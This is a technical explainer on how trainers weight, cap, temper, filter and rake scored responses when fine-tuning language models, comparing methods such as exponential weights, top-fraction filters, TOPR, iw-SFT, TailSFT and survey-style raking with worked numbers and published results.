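A trainer can also choose the temperature to limit the largest weight. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does this for the tokens within a response, whose weights average 1. The trainer sets the limit, and the algorithm doubles the temperature from 1 until no token's weight exceeds it, then narrows the range to find the smallest temperature that works. Because the temperature never falls below 1, the method can't magnify tiny differences without limit, as a pure ESS target can.

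### Capping and tempering compared

Raising the temperature to even out the weights is called tempering. The table compares a cap of 5 at β = 0.5 with no cap at two higher temperatures. A temperature of 0.86 gives the same ESS as the cap, and 1.2 gives the same limit on the best response's share.

| | Cap of 5, β = 0.5 | No cap, β = 0.86 | No cap, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
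| Mean advantage | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Best response's share | 34% | 44% | 34% |
| Second-best response's share | 34% | 20% | 19% |
| Share of the four below-average responses | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| KL divergence from equal weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

At equal ESS, the cap and the higher temperature have nearly the same mean advantage. The higher temperature gives the best response 2.3 times the weight of the second best and leaves 15% of the weight on below-average responses. The cap leaves only 9% on below-average responses but gives the top two almost equal weight.

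The choice between a cap and a higher temperature depends on what the trainer wants to limit. Exponential weights give the highest possible mean reward for a given KL divergence from the sampler, as the REPS argument shows, so tempering is the right tool for staying close to the sampler. If the trainer wants to keep one response from dominating the update, a cap lowers the mean advantage much less. Holding the best response to 34% of the weight by temperature alone lowers the mean advantage to 0.59, because a higher temperature also shifts weight towards the poor responses.

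Neither capping nor tempering gives the highest possible mean advantage for a given ESS. The weights that do are proportional to the advantage minus a threshold, and are zero below the threshold. In the batch, a threshold of −0.52 gives an ESS of 3.8 and a mean advantage of 0.85. This is only slightly better than either method, so ESS alone is a weak reason to prefer one to the other. The reliability of the highest scores matters more, because only tempering still gives the best responses different weights.

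## Is it better to filter responses than to weight them?

Filtered fine-tuning trains with equal weight on the responses that pass a test and ignores the rest. If rewards follow a bell curve and only a small share of responses pass, a filter raises the average reward by more than exponential weights do at the same effective sample size (ESS), but exponential weights do better at the same KL divergence from the sampler. Neither method wins consistently in experiments, partly because the baseline, the size of the network and the treatment of bad responses matter at least as much as the shape of the weights.

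### Common filters

The simplest filter keeps only correct answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and the model trains on those that pass. Many researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) puts STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this group.

With pass/fail rewards, this filter is the limit of exponential weighting as the temperature β approaches zero. On the prompt with a 10% success rate, the filter's target contains only correct answers and its ESS fraction is 10%. With such rewards, weighting rules differ only in the ratio of the weight on correct answers to the weight on wrong ones, so filters and smooth weights differ in shape only for graded scores.

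A correctness filter also skips any group with no correct answer, whereas self-normalised weights train the model to imitate that group's wrong answers. But with filtering, a prompt with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many training examples as one with a 10% success rate.

When scores are graded, a trainer can keep the top fraction f of the responses to each prompt, or generate n responses and imitate only the best. Best-of-n is also a weighting rule. A response that scores higher than a share u of the sampler's output will outscore n − 1 other random responses with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so its density ratio is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average squared ratio is n²/(2n − 1), which gives an ESS fraction of (2n − 1)/n², or 23% for the best of eight.

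Training only on the best response in each group of eight wastes information. A trainer with 64 responses to a prompt could split them into eight groups and train on the eight winners. Weighting all 64 by their chance of winning in a random group of eight has the same target on average, but gives an effective sample size of about 14 instead of 8.

### The filter as an extreme cap

As shown earlier, capping exponential weights is equivalent to limiting the density ratio to some value k. If the temperature then goes to zero while k stays fixed, the KL penalty disappears and training maximises the average reward, subject to no response becoming more than k times as probable as it was under the sampler. The solution is to raise the best response to this limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They do so once the set of raised responses includes the top 1/k of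 the sampler's output, so the result is the top-f filter with f = 1/k.

A fixed cap c on the raw weights leads instead to the filter described earlier, which keeps every response above the baseline.

A filter that keeps the top fraction f of responses has a density ratio of 1/f for the responses it keeps and 0 for the others. The mean squared ratio is f · (1/f)² = 1/f, so the ESS fraction is f. AI-safety researchers use the term "quantilizer" for an agent that follows the same rule, picking at random from the top fraction of its options.

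Tied rewards complicate the rule. With pass/fail rewards, a top-10% filter on a prompt with a 90% success rate discards most of the correct answers for no benefit. At a 1% success rate, nine out of ten responses it keeps are wrong.

### Comparison at the same effective sample size

The table compares four rules for normally distributed rewards, with each ESS fraction set to 10% (10.2% for best-of-n, because n must be a whole number). Under the last rule, the weight is zero below a reward threshold and proportional to the excess above it. KL divergence is in nats (natural-log units).

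| Rule | Rise in mean reward, in standard deviations | KL divergence from the sampler | Largest density ratio | Responses with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.52 | 1.15 | no limit | all |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 2.30 | 10 | 10% |
| Best of 19 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 19 | all |
| Linear above a threshold | 1.87 | 2.10 | no limit | 17% |

Exponential weights do worst by this measure for two reasons. They put 6% of the target's probability on responses below the sampler's average, and they give very large weights to a few exceptional responses, which greatly reduces the ESS because its formula squares the weights. A response three standard deviations above the mean has a density ratio of about 30 with exponential weights, compared with 10 under the filter.

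The filter's advantage disappears when selection is mild. The two rules tie at an ESS fraction of about 42%, and at 50% exponential weights raise the mean by 0.83 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for keeping the top half. Capped exponential weights can beat both the filter and uncapped weights. The earlier example, with a temperature of half a standard deviation and a cap of 20, had an ESS fraction of 29% and raised the mean by 1.26 standard deviations. At the same ESS fraction, keeping the top 29% raises it by 1.18 and uncapped exponential weights raise it by 1.11.

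In the batch of eight responses used so far, filtering does no better than weighting at a similar ESS. Training on the top four responses gives an ESS of 4 and a mean advantage of 0.70, while exponential weights with almost the same ESS give 0.77. Training on the top two gives 1.15, and exponential weights at β = 0.5, which also have an ESS of 2.0, give 1.16.

At equal KL divergence, the order reverses, and exponential weights raise the mean reward more than the filter does. At 2.30 nats, they raise it by 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.76 for the filter. At 1.15 nats, where the filter has to keep the top 32% of responses, the increases are 1.52 and 1.13. However, the ESS fraction of exponential weights at 2.30 nats is only 1%, compared with 10% for the filter. A filter's ESS fraction is always exp(−KL), the highest possible at a given KL divergence.

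It is therefore better to compare filtering and weighting at equal ESS when scored responses are scarce, and at equal KL when the trainer has plenty of responses and mainly wants the model to stay close to the sampler.

### Why each measure favours its own weights

All three results come from one calculation. Write ρ for a response's density ratio, and suppose that the trainer maximises the average of ρ · r under the sampler, minus β times the average of some penalty h(ρ). Raising ρ a little for one response adds its reward r, costs β · h′(ρ) in extra penalty, and takes probability from other responses, at a price λ that is the same for every response. At the optimum, gains and costs balance wherever ρ is positive:

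r = λ + β · h′(ρ)

The penalty determines the shape of the weights:

- For KL divergence, h(ρ) = ρ log ρ and h′(ρ) = 1 + log ρ. Solving for ρ gives a weight proportional to exp(r/β).
- For chi-squared divergence, which determines the ESS fraction, h(ρ) = ρ²/2 up to a constant and h′(ρ) = ρ. The weight is (r − λ)/β above the threshold λ and zero below it.
- For a limit on the largest density ratio, h is zero up to k and infinite beyond it. Every response above a threshold gets k and every other response gets zero, which is a filter.

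The logarithm in the KL penalty rises slowly, so the penalty on very large ratios is light. The penalty's slope falls without limit as the ratio ρ approaches zero, so it is never optimal to remove a response completely. The chi-squared penalty penalizes large ratios heavily but lets the weight reach zero.

Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, use a family of weights that runs from the exponential to the filter. They point out that exponential weights are positive for every action, however bad. Their replacement is the q-exponential. With a for its index, usually written q, and x for the advantage divided by the temperature, the weight is

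[1 + (1 − a)x]₊^(1/(1 − a))

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. As a approaches 1, this becomes exp(x). At a = 0 it is 1 + x, which is linear above a threshold. As a falls towards minus infinity, the weight tends to 1 for every response above the baseline and 0 for every response below it. For any a below 1, actions whose advantage is less than −β/(1 − a) get no weight.

Zhu, Wang and Nagai chose a = 0, so their threshold is the baseline minus the temperature. If the baseline is the average reward, this limits how selective the weights can be. With normal rewards, the ESS fraction can't fall below 1/π, or about 32%, and the mean reward can't rise by more than 1.25 standard deviations in one round. The linear rule in the table has a threshold 0.95 standard deviations above the average, so it would need a higher baseline.

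Their method outscored four established algorithms in a simulation of medical dosing and was competitive on simulated robots. It also trains two policies, a broad one that learns from the data and a narrow one that acts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Filtering in rounds

Suppose a trainer keeps the top tenth of the responses, fits the model to them, samples from the new model and repeats. If the model fits each filtered set exactly, then after three rounds it imitates the top thousandth of the original sampler's responses. Each round has an ESS fraction of 10%, but relative to the original sampler the fraction is 0.1% and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. A trainer who checks only the latest round would miss how far the model has moved.

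Best-of-n compounds in the same way, so three rounds of best-of-eight are equivalent to one round of best-of-512. A fixed correctness filter doesn't compound, because once the model fits the filtered responses exactly, every response it generates passes and further rounds change nothing.

Filtering in rounds takes far fewer samples than filtering once. To train on 100 responses from the top 0.1% in one step, the trainer would have to generate 100,000. Three rounds of 1,000 responses, keeping the best 100 each time, also end with 100 such responses if the model learns the general pattern of good responses in each round and not just the 100 examples it saw.

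In theory, filters lose their advantage over exponential weights after several rounds. With normal rewards and an ESS fraction of 10% in every round, the top-tenth filter raises the mean by 1.76, 2.67 and 3.37 standard deviations after one, two and three rounds, while exponential weights raise it by 1.52, 3.03 and 4.55. A filter leaves rewards bunched just above its threshold, with a spread of only 0.41 standard deviations after the first round, so the next round has less variation to select from. Exponential weights shift the whole distribution upwards without narrowing it. The 4.55 figure requires the bell curve to continue far beyond anything in the original data, to a level that the sampler reaches about once in 370,000 responses. Real scores often have a maximum, in which case both rules eventually reach it.

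### Reusing a filtered dataset

Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that filtered fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on expected reward. They apply the inequality behind Mukherjee and colleagues' bound, u ≥ 1 + log u with u = π/μ, to rewards of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest. Apart from constants, the resulting bound is the average log-probability of the accepted responses, which is the objective of filtered fine-tuning. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the sampler, as it does with raw reward weights.

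For example, suppose the data come from a player who chose at random between two levers, the left of which pays out half the time and the right always. Filtering discards the failures, which showed that the left lever is unreliable, and two thirds of the remaining plays are pulls of the right lever. The trained policy therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, although always pulling it would earn 1.

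To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce a further distribution π′ and apply the inequality to π/π′ instead of π/μ:

expected reward ≥ E_μ[(π′/μ) · r · (1 + log(π/π′))]

The two sides are equal when π′ = π, but in practice π′ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training. The loss is the ordinary filtered fine-tuning loss with each accepted response weighted by π′/μ. This method is called importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT.

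Weighting by π′/μ makes the old data stand in for new samples from π′, so each update of π′ imitates another round of sampling and filtering. In the lever example, fitting π′ exactly at each update raises the share of right pulls from 2/3 to 4/5, then to 8/9, and on toward 1. This needs no new data, but the weights become more unequal with every update. Qin and Springenberg warn that the weights can grow without bound or effectively discard much of the filtered data, so they limit and smooth them.

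One test of iw-SFT used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1,000 curated reasoning examples written by another model. That model's probabilities could not be computed, so the starting model served as μ. The weights therefore measured how far the trained model had moved from its starting point, not how far it was from the model that wrote the examples. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. On MATH500 they were nearly equal.

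The AIME gain is three of 30 questions. In the published model's documentation, Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 53.3% on the first 2025 AIME paper, which has 15 questions. The ordinary model scored 60.0%, one question more.

Other groups' tests are less favourable to iw-SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT behaves similarly to its own method during training but reaches a lower final performance. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Accuracy averaged 33.0% with iw-SFT and 33.4% with equal weights, although iw-SFT took about 16 times as long to train.

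Zhu, Su and colleagues were mainly interested in a related method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). DFT multiplies the loss on each token of a demonstration by the probability that the model currently assigns to that token. Probable examples get more weight, which makes them even more probable. According to Zhu, Su and colleagues, this loop concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data and lowers the effective sample size. Their remedy, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model and the model being trained.

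| Training data | Equal weights | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 10,000 examples | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| Medical questions, 100,000 examples | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics, 30,000 examples | 19.9% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples | 19.2% | 26.0% | 30.5% |

The mathematics results are for Qwen2.5-7B. In a second comparison in the same paper, DFT scored only 26.0% on the smaller medical set, so small differences in the table aren't very reliable. The KL penalty alone didn't help on that set either, since equal weights with the penalty scored 31.0%, below equal weights without it. ASFT's gain therefore seems to come from combining unequal weights with a limit on how far they can move the model.

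### Flat filters and graded weights on robot data

Qin and Springenberg also compared a flat filter with graded weights on recordings of simulated robots. The flat filter kept the top 10% of episodes. The graded version combined the top 10%, the top 5% and the top 2%, so the top 2% counted three times, the next 3% twice and the remaining 5% once. These weights roughly follow the linear rule. With normally distributed scores, they would have an ESS fraction of 8.3% and raise the mean by 1.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.84 for a flat filter with the same ESS.

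The next table shows scores on recordings of varied quality, next to published results for AWAC and implicit Q-learning, which both use exponential weights.

| Robot | Flat filter | Graded weights | Graded weights with iw-SFT | AWAC | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Hopper | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 94.7 |
| Walker | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 73.9 |

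Graded weights beat the flat filter on all three robots, as the theory predicts, but most of the gains were about as large as the standard deviations between runs, which ranged from 2.9 to 7.3. On recordings of expert behaviour, the flat and graded versions were practically equal. Results differ far more between the two exponential methods, AWAC and implicit Q-learning, than between the flat and graded filters. AWAC and implicit Q-learning weight actions by the same formula but estimate the advantages differently, so the quality of those estimates probably matters more here than the shape of the weights.

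Graded weights helped more in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to handle several objects in order. Qin and Springenberg pre-trained a policy on partly successful recordings and fine-tuned it on the best 5% of a fully successful set. Over three runs, the flat filter averaged 45.6, graded weights 58.2, and graded weights with iw-SFT 61.8. Imitating the whole successful set gave a score of 62.5.

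### What discarding bad responses costs

A filter ignores bad responses, whereas reinforcement learning can also make them less probable. The obvious way to do this is to weight correct responses +1 and wrong ones −1, but this is dangerous when the responses come from an older model. The loss can fall without limit as the probability of a wrong response approaches zero, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped producing the response.

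Le Roux and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called TOPR. Correct responses get a weight of 1, as in a filter. Each wrong response gets a negative weight whose size is its likelihood ratio π/μ, capped at 1, so its effect shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using 16 attempts at each training problem. Training with plain ±1 weights worked at first but then collapsed, until most of the model's output was unusable. Training on correct responses alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. TOPR's gain came mainly from problems the model had previously solved rarely or never. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

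Filtering for correctness already gives the model a target that is always correct on the training problems. Adding wrong responses can't make that target more accurate, so their benefit must come from helping the model approach it faster or generalize better to new problems.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between correct and wrong responses. They built two sets of 50,000 responses, with 10% correct in one and 50% in the other, and then changed the baseline b. A baseline of b gives correct responses a weight of 1 − b and wrong ones a weight of 1 + b, before the likelihood ratio applies. If half the responses are correct, b = 0.8 reduces their effective share to 10%, while b = −1 removes the wrong responses, which is pure filtering. In both sets, accuracy was highest when correct responses made up an effective 10–20% of the data, and it fell markedly once their effective share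 passed 50%.

When training was repeated over several rounds, keeping only one correct response per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, from 75.4% with uniform sampling. This worked less well in early rounds on MATH, where correct responses were scarce.

These results are strong evidence against discarding wrong answers in mathematics, where a program can check each answer reliably. The results depend on TOPR's fading weights, since the plain ±1 weights did worse than filtering.

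### Filtering out what the model already knows

A filter can also remove good responses that the model has already learned. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this to preserve variety before reinforcement learning, which needs the model to produce a correct answer at least occasionally. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of familiar examples, which makes other responses less likely, including some useful ones.

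TailSFT records the loss on every example before training starts. At each step, it drops the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since then and trains on the rest. Malladi and colleagues analyse a version that drops an example once its probability reaches a fixed multiple of its probability under the original model. This limits the density ratio by ending training on the example instead of capping its weight. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a suitable limit preserves coverage of good responses at least as well as standard fine-tuning or any fixed probability threshold.

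They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on four mathematics and coding datasets and compared TailSFT with standard fine-tuning in 18 combinations of dataset and test. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose in 15 of the 18, by up to 16.8 percentage points. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in nine and fell in nine.

Malladi and colleagues then continued training with the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. In all five comparisons, the models that started from TailSFT ended with higher single-attempt accuracy than those that started from standard fine-tuning, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On the coding test, the TailSFT models had been less accurate before GRPO. With one dataset, TailSFT went from 51.4% to 73.5%, while standard fine-tuning went from 53.0% to 69.6%.

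The experiments show that single-attempt accuracy is a poor way to compare filters if more training will follow. They used existing instruction datasets, so they didn't test the rule on a model's own scored responses.

### Drawing examples in proportion to their weight

A trainer can sample examples with probability proportional to their weights and train on them equally, instead of multiplying each example's loss by its weight. Both methods have the same target distribution. With a large stored dataset and an ESS fraction of 10%, a weighted batch of 256 random examples has an effective sample size of about 26, while a batch of 256 sampled in proportion to weight has one of nearly 256. Sampling this way also avoids the bias from normalising the weights within each batch.

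The gain is only in computation, because the stored dataset still contains no more information than its own ESS indicates. Drawing eight times from the batch of eight, with the original weights at β = 0.5, would give on average about five copies of the best response and fewer than three distinct responses.

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether noisy weights explain why robot-learning methods do worse when their data mix several tasks. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they compared AWAC, which weights the loss, with ASAC, a version that draws examples in proportion to the same exponential weights. Using recordings from four simulated bodies, AWAC had a total score of 367 with each of two large network designs, while ASAC scored 356 with one and 365 with the other.

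Results varied on other data. In maze tasks, ASAC scored higher with both designs (441 against 425, and 409 against 366). On datasets in which 90% of the episodes came from random behaviour, ASAC scored higher with one design (417 against 366) and lower with the other (400 against 432). Cetin and colleagues conclude that the variance of the weighted loss wasn't the limiting factor for AWAC on the mixed data. Larger networks alone raised AWAC's total on that data from 276 to 356.

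## Can raking stop one kind of prompt or response from dominating?

Raking rescales the weights until each category of prompt or response has a chosen share of the total. It can stop coding prompts or long responses from taking most of the weight, which a cap on individual weights can't do. However, equal shares of the weight don't guarantee equal influence on the model, and raking can itself create extreme weights.

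### How a category comes to dominate

As shown earlier, generously scored prompts count for more when a trainer pools reward weights without normalising them. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* describes the same problem with robots, where weighting logged episodes by their total reward can favour those that started from a lucky position. To correct for this, the paper uses the reward expected from each starting position as a baseline.

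A baseline doesn't correct for differences in reward spread between prompts. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the baseline is their mean, the average weight is exp(s²/(2β²)). This is 1.6 when s equals β and 7.4 when s is 2β, so a prompt with the larger spread counts 4.5 times as much as one with the smaller spread.

Weighting also changes the mix of responses to each prompt. Suppose half the responses are long, the scorer scores long responses β higher on average, and the scores have the same spread in both groups. Long responses then receive 73% of the weight. The same arithmetic applies to any property correlated with the score, such as the language of a response or whether it is a refusal.

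A cap on individual weights may not stop one kind of prompt or response from dominating. If long responses all have a weight of 2.7 and short ones a weight of 1, a cap of 5 changes nothing. And if 80 out of 100 responses answer coding prompts and all the weights are equal, coding has 80% of the total weight under any cap.

### Raking a two-by-two table

Suppose a batch contains safety and coding prompts, and the responses are either short or long. The weights total 10 for safety-short, 10 for safety-long, 20 for coding-short and 60 for coding-long. The trainer wants the weights for each prompt type and each response length to total 50.

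Raking adjusts one variable at a time. Safety prompts have a total weight of 20 and coding prompts have 80, so the first step multiplies the safety weights by 2.5 and the coding weights by 0.625. Both prompt types now total 50, but short responses total 37.5 and long ones 62.5. The second step multiplies the weights of short responses by 1.33 and those of long responses by 0.8. This corrects the lengths but moves the prompt-type totals slightly away from 50, so the procedure repeats.

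| | Safety-short | Safety-long | Coding-short | Coding-long | All safety | All short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Pass 1, prompt type | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Pass 1, length | 33.3 | 20 | 16.7 | 30 | 53.3 | 50 |
| Pass 2, prompt type | 31.3 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 32.1 | 50 | 49.1 |
| Pass 2, length | 31.8 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 31.6 | 50.2 | 50 |
| Limit | 31.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 31.7 | 50 | 50 |

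Every step multiplies all the weights in a cell by the same factor, so a response with twice the weight of another in its cell still has twice the weight at the end. Raking also preserves the odds ratio, which measures how strongly prompt type and length are associated. At the start it is (10 × 60) / (10 × 20) = 3. Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant changes the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 3. The odds ratio and the row and column totals determine the limit. With all totals at 50, the cells must be a, 50 − a, 50 − a and a, and (a / (50 − a))² = 3 gives a = 31.7.

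Coding responses therefore remain longer than safety responses, but both become shorter. The share of long responses falls from 75% to 63% for coding and from 50% to 37% for safety. A trainer who wants to change only the balance between prompt types should stop after the first step.

### What raking minimises

Among all weights that meet the totals, raking finds those closest to the starting weights in KL divergence. Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, write the distance between the starting weights d and the new weights w as

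Σ [w log(w/d) + d − w]

When the two sets have the same total, the last two terms cancel and the rest is proportional to the KL divergence. To minimise this distance subject to the totals, set the derivative for each response, log(w/d), equal to a constant for its prompt type plus a constant for its length:

w = d · exp(a_type + b_length)

Raking multiplies the old weight by a factor for the prompt type and a factor for the length.

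W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed raking for census tables in 1940. They apparently believed that it solved a least-squares problem, according to *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (Deville and Särndal, 1990). Fienberg later gave a simple geometric proof that it converges for two-way tables in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*. Ruschendorf extended the KL result to continuous distributions in *Convergence of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure* (1995).

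Exponential reward weights solve the same kind of problem as raking, but the constraint fixes the weighted mean reward instead of the category totals. With equal starting weights, the derivative condition gives weights proportional to exp(λr), where λ is chosen to produce the required mean. These are the usual reward weights with β = 1/λ. Watson and Peters derive the same result by reversing the REPS problem, so that training minimises the divergence for a fixed mean reward. In the earlier batch of eight responses, requiring a mean advantage of 1.16 gives β = 0.5 and the same weights as before.

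Computing reward weights and then raking them therefore solves a single optimisation problem. Let q now be a distribution over pairs of prompts and responses, chosen to maximise E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ μ) while meeting the category totals. By the identity that produced the exponential weights, this objective equals a constant minus β · KL(q ‖ p), so the best q is the distribution closest to p that meets the totals. Raking the reward weights finds this distribution.

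The raked weight can also be written as

exp((r + β · a_type + β · b_length) / β)

Raking therefore has the same effect as adding a bonus or penalty to the reward for each category. The adjustment for prompt type is the same for every response to a prompt, so it changes how much the prompt counts but not what the model should learn to answer. The adjustment for length does change what the model should learn, and it does so for every prompt. In the example, it multiplies the weight of short responses by 1.7 relative to long ones, which is equivalent to a reward bonus of 0.55β for being short. Raking lets trainers choose the share of long responses and then computes the length penalty, whereas many trainers set the penalty by hand and see what lengths result.

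### Normalising within each prompt

With only one category variable, raking finishes in a single step. It multiplies each category's weights by the desired total divided by the current one, and no second variable disturbs the result. Survey statisticians call this poststratification. Deville and Särndal show that a wide class of distance measures give the same answer in this case, so the choice of KL divergence doesn't matter.

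If each prompt is its own category and every prompt should have the same total weight, this step divides each weight by the sum of the weights for its prompt. This gives the self-normalised weights discussed earlier, so normalising within each prompt is the simplest form of raking. It removes differences in total weight between prompts caused by generous or widely spread scores. In the earlier pass/fail example, the hard prompt counted 6.4 times as much as the easy one, and normalising makes them count equally. It does not remove the small-group bias described earlier.

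Per-prompt normalisation can't correct the mix of prompts in the dataset. If 80% of the prompts are about coding, coding still gets 80% of the weight. Normalisation also can't control the overall share of long responses, which requires a second variable. With only eight responses per prompt, a trainer would have to balance length across many prompts, because some prompts will have only long responses or only short ones.

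### Limiting the weights while meeting the totals

Raking can make the weights much more unequal. If each of the 100 responses in the two-by-two table starts with a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. Raking reduces it to 60, because each safety-short response ends up with six times the weight of a coding-long one. The effect is worse if a cell depends on one response. If a single high-scoring response supplies all 10 units of weight in the safety-short cell, raking raises its share of the batch's total weight from 10% to 32%.

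Battaglia, Izrael and Ball (2018), in *How to Navigate in a Maze of the Raking Macro*, give an example from a survey of flu vaccination among 2,438 American health workers. The starting weights were equal. Non-clinical support staff made up 1.6% of the sample but should have been 9.8%, and several other groups were also far from their targets. After raking, the largest weight was 11.7 times the mean. The coefficient of variation of the weights was 1.117, so by Kish's formula the sample was worth about 1,085 equally weighted people.

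If the largest weights are trimmed after raking, the weighted totals usually no longer match their targets. Battaglia and colleagues instead trim during raking. Within each category, their program cuts the weights that are too large, raises those that are too small, and redistributes the difference as described earlier. It repeats this for up to 50 cycles before moving to the next category.

On the vaccination survey, their first attempt limited weights to ten times the mean and also limited how far each person's weight could rise, but the raking did not converge. It converged when they trimmed only the weights that broke both limits, but this reduced just three weights and left the coefficient of variation at 1.116. It failed again when they lowered the overall limit to six times the mean. They then loosened the limits on small weights and tightened the limit on how far each person's weight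 could rise, from six times to four. This run also failed to converge, but all variables except one matched their targets to within 0.1 percentage points. Battaglia and colleagues suggest accepting a looser match for a variable like the remaining one.

Calibration, whose standard version Deville and Särndal published in 1992, builds the limits into the problem from the start. The new weight is w = d · F(u), where u is the sum of the constants for a response's categories, and the program solves for the constants that meet all the totals. Raking is the case F(u) = exp(u). Other choices of F correspond to other measures of distance, and some keep w/d between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The next table shows four versions applied to the two-by-two example, with L = 0 and U = 3 for the two bounded ones.

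| Version | F(u) | Safety-short and coding-long, each | Safety-long and coding-short, each | Largest w/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + u | 28.1 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Raking | exp(u) | 31.7 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Truncated raking | exp(u), at most 3 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Logistic | 3exp(1.5u) / (2 + exp(1.5u)) | 27.4 | 22.6 | 2.7 |

All four versions meet every total. The linear version minimises a chi-squared distance and is the quickest to compute, but it can produce negative weights. Truncated raking differs from ordinary raking only as far as the limit requires. The logistic version's weights approach their limits gradually but never reach them. Only ordinary raking preserves the odds ratio of 3.

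Deville and Särndal prove that all versions give nearly the same estimates in large samples, provided the starting weights already match the known totals except for sampling error. When a trainer deliberately moves safety prompts from 20% to 50% of the weight, this assumption fails, so the choice of F continues to matter however much data there is.

If the limits are too tight, no set of weights can satisfy them and still meet the totals. In the example, the total weight of the safety prompts has to grow by a factor of 2.5, so there is no solution with U below 2.5. Alternating between raking and trimming would have the same problem, but the only sign of it might be a failure to converge.

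The limits apply to the ratio of new to old weights, so a response whose reward weight was extreme before calibration can still have an extreme weight afterward. A trainer can prevent this by starting from equal weights and imposing the mean reward, the category totals and the upper limit U together. The resulting weights are exponential reward weights with a bonus for each category and a cap at U. Since the starting weights are equal, U is the limit k on the density ratio described earlier.

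### Controlling the output of a language model

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied the same mathematics to a language model. They specify the average values of certain features of the model's output, such as the fraction of texts that mention a woman, and look for the distribution with those averages closest to the original model in KL divergence. The solution is the original distribution times exp(Σλφ), where each φ is a feature and each λ is that feature's constant.

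Requiring every text to have a certain feature filters out the texts that lack it. A trainer can combine this requirement with a target average for another feature. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) includes an example in which all texts must be about science and half must mention a woman.

The method has two stages:

1. Draw a large sample from the original model, give each text the weight exp(Σλφ), and adjust the constants until the weighted averages are close to the desired ones.
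2. Train a network to imitate the weighted distribution, using a weighted log-likelihood gradient. Whenever the network gets closer to the target than the model that supplies the samples, it takes over as the sampler.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that wrote biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women. They set a target of 50%, and the trained model reached about 36%. In a second test with four targets at once, biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and those of artists from about 10% to 32%; the target for each was 40%. Biographies of sportspeople fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, with a target of 10%.

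The shortfall arose mainly in the second stage, since the first stops only when the weighted averages are close to the targets. Khalifa and colleagues describe imitating the target with a network as the hard part. A trainer who rakes the weights should therefore also measure the mix of responses that the finished model produces. Imitation is also harder when the effective sample size is small. Raising a category from 7.4% to 50% requires weighting its texts 12.5 times as heavily as the rest, which reduces the effective sample size to 27% of the number of texts.

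These experiments had no reward to maximise beyond the required features. Neither they nor the survey studies tested raking on reward weights, so there is no direct evidence here on whether raking improves a fine-tuned model. The theory shows only what the raked loss trains the model to imitate.

### Setting prompt weights directly

A trainer can also set each prompt's weight by rule. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* trains on one expert solution per problem and multiplies its loss by 1 minus the model's current success rate on that problem. A problem with a 10% success rate counts nine times as much as one with a 90% rate. The method estimates the success rate from two attempts, so a problem the model solves half the time gets a weight of zero in a quarter of cases.

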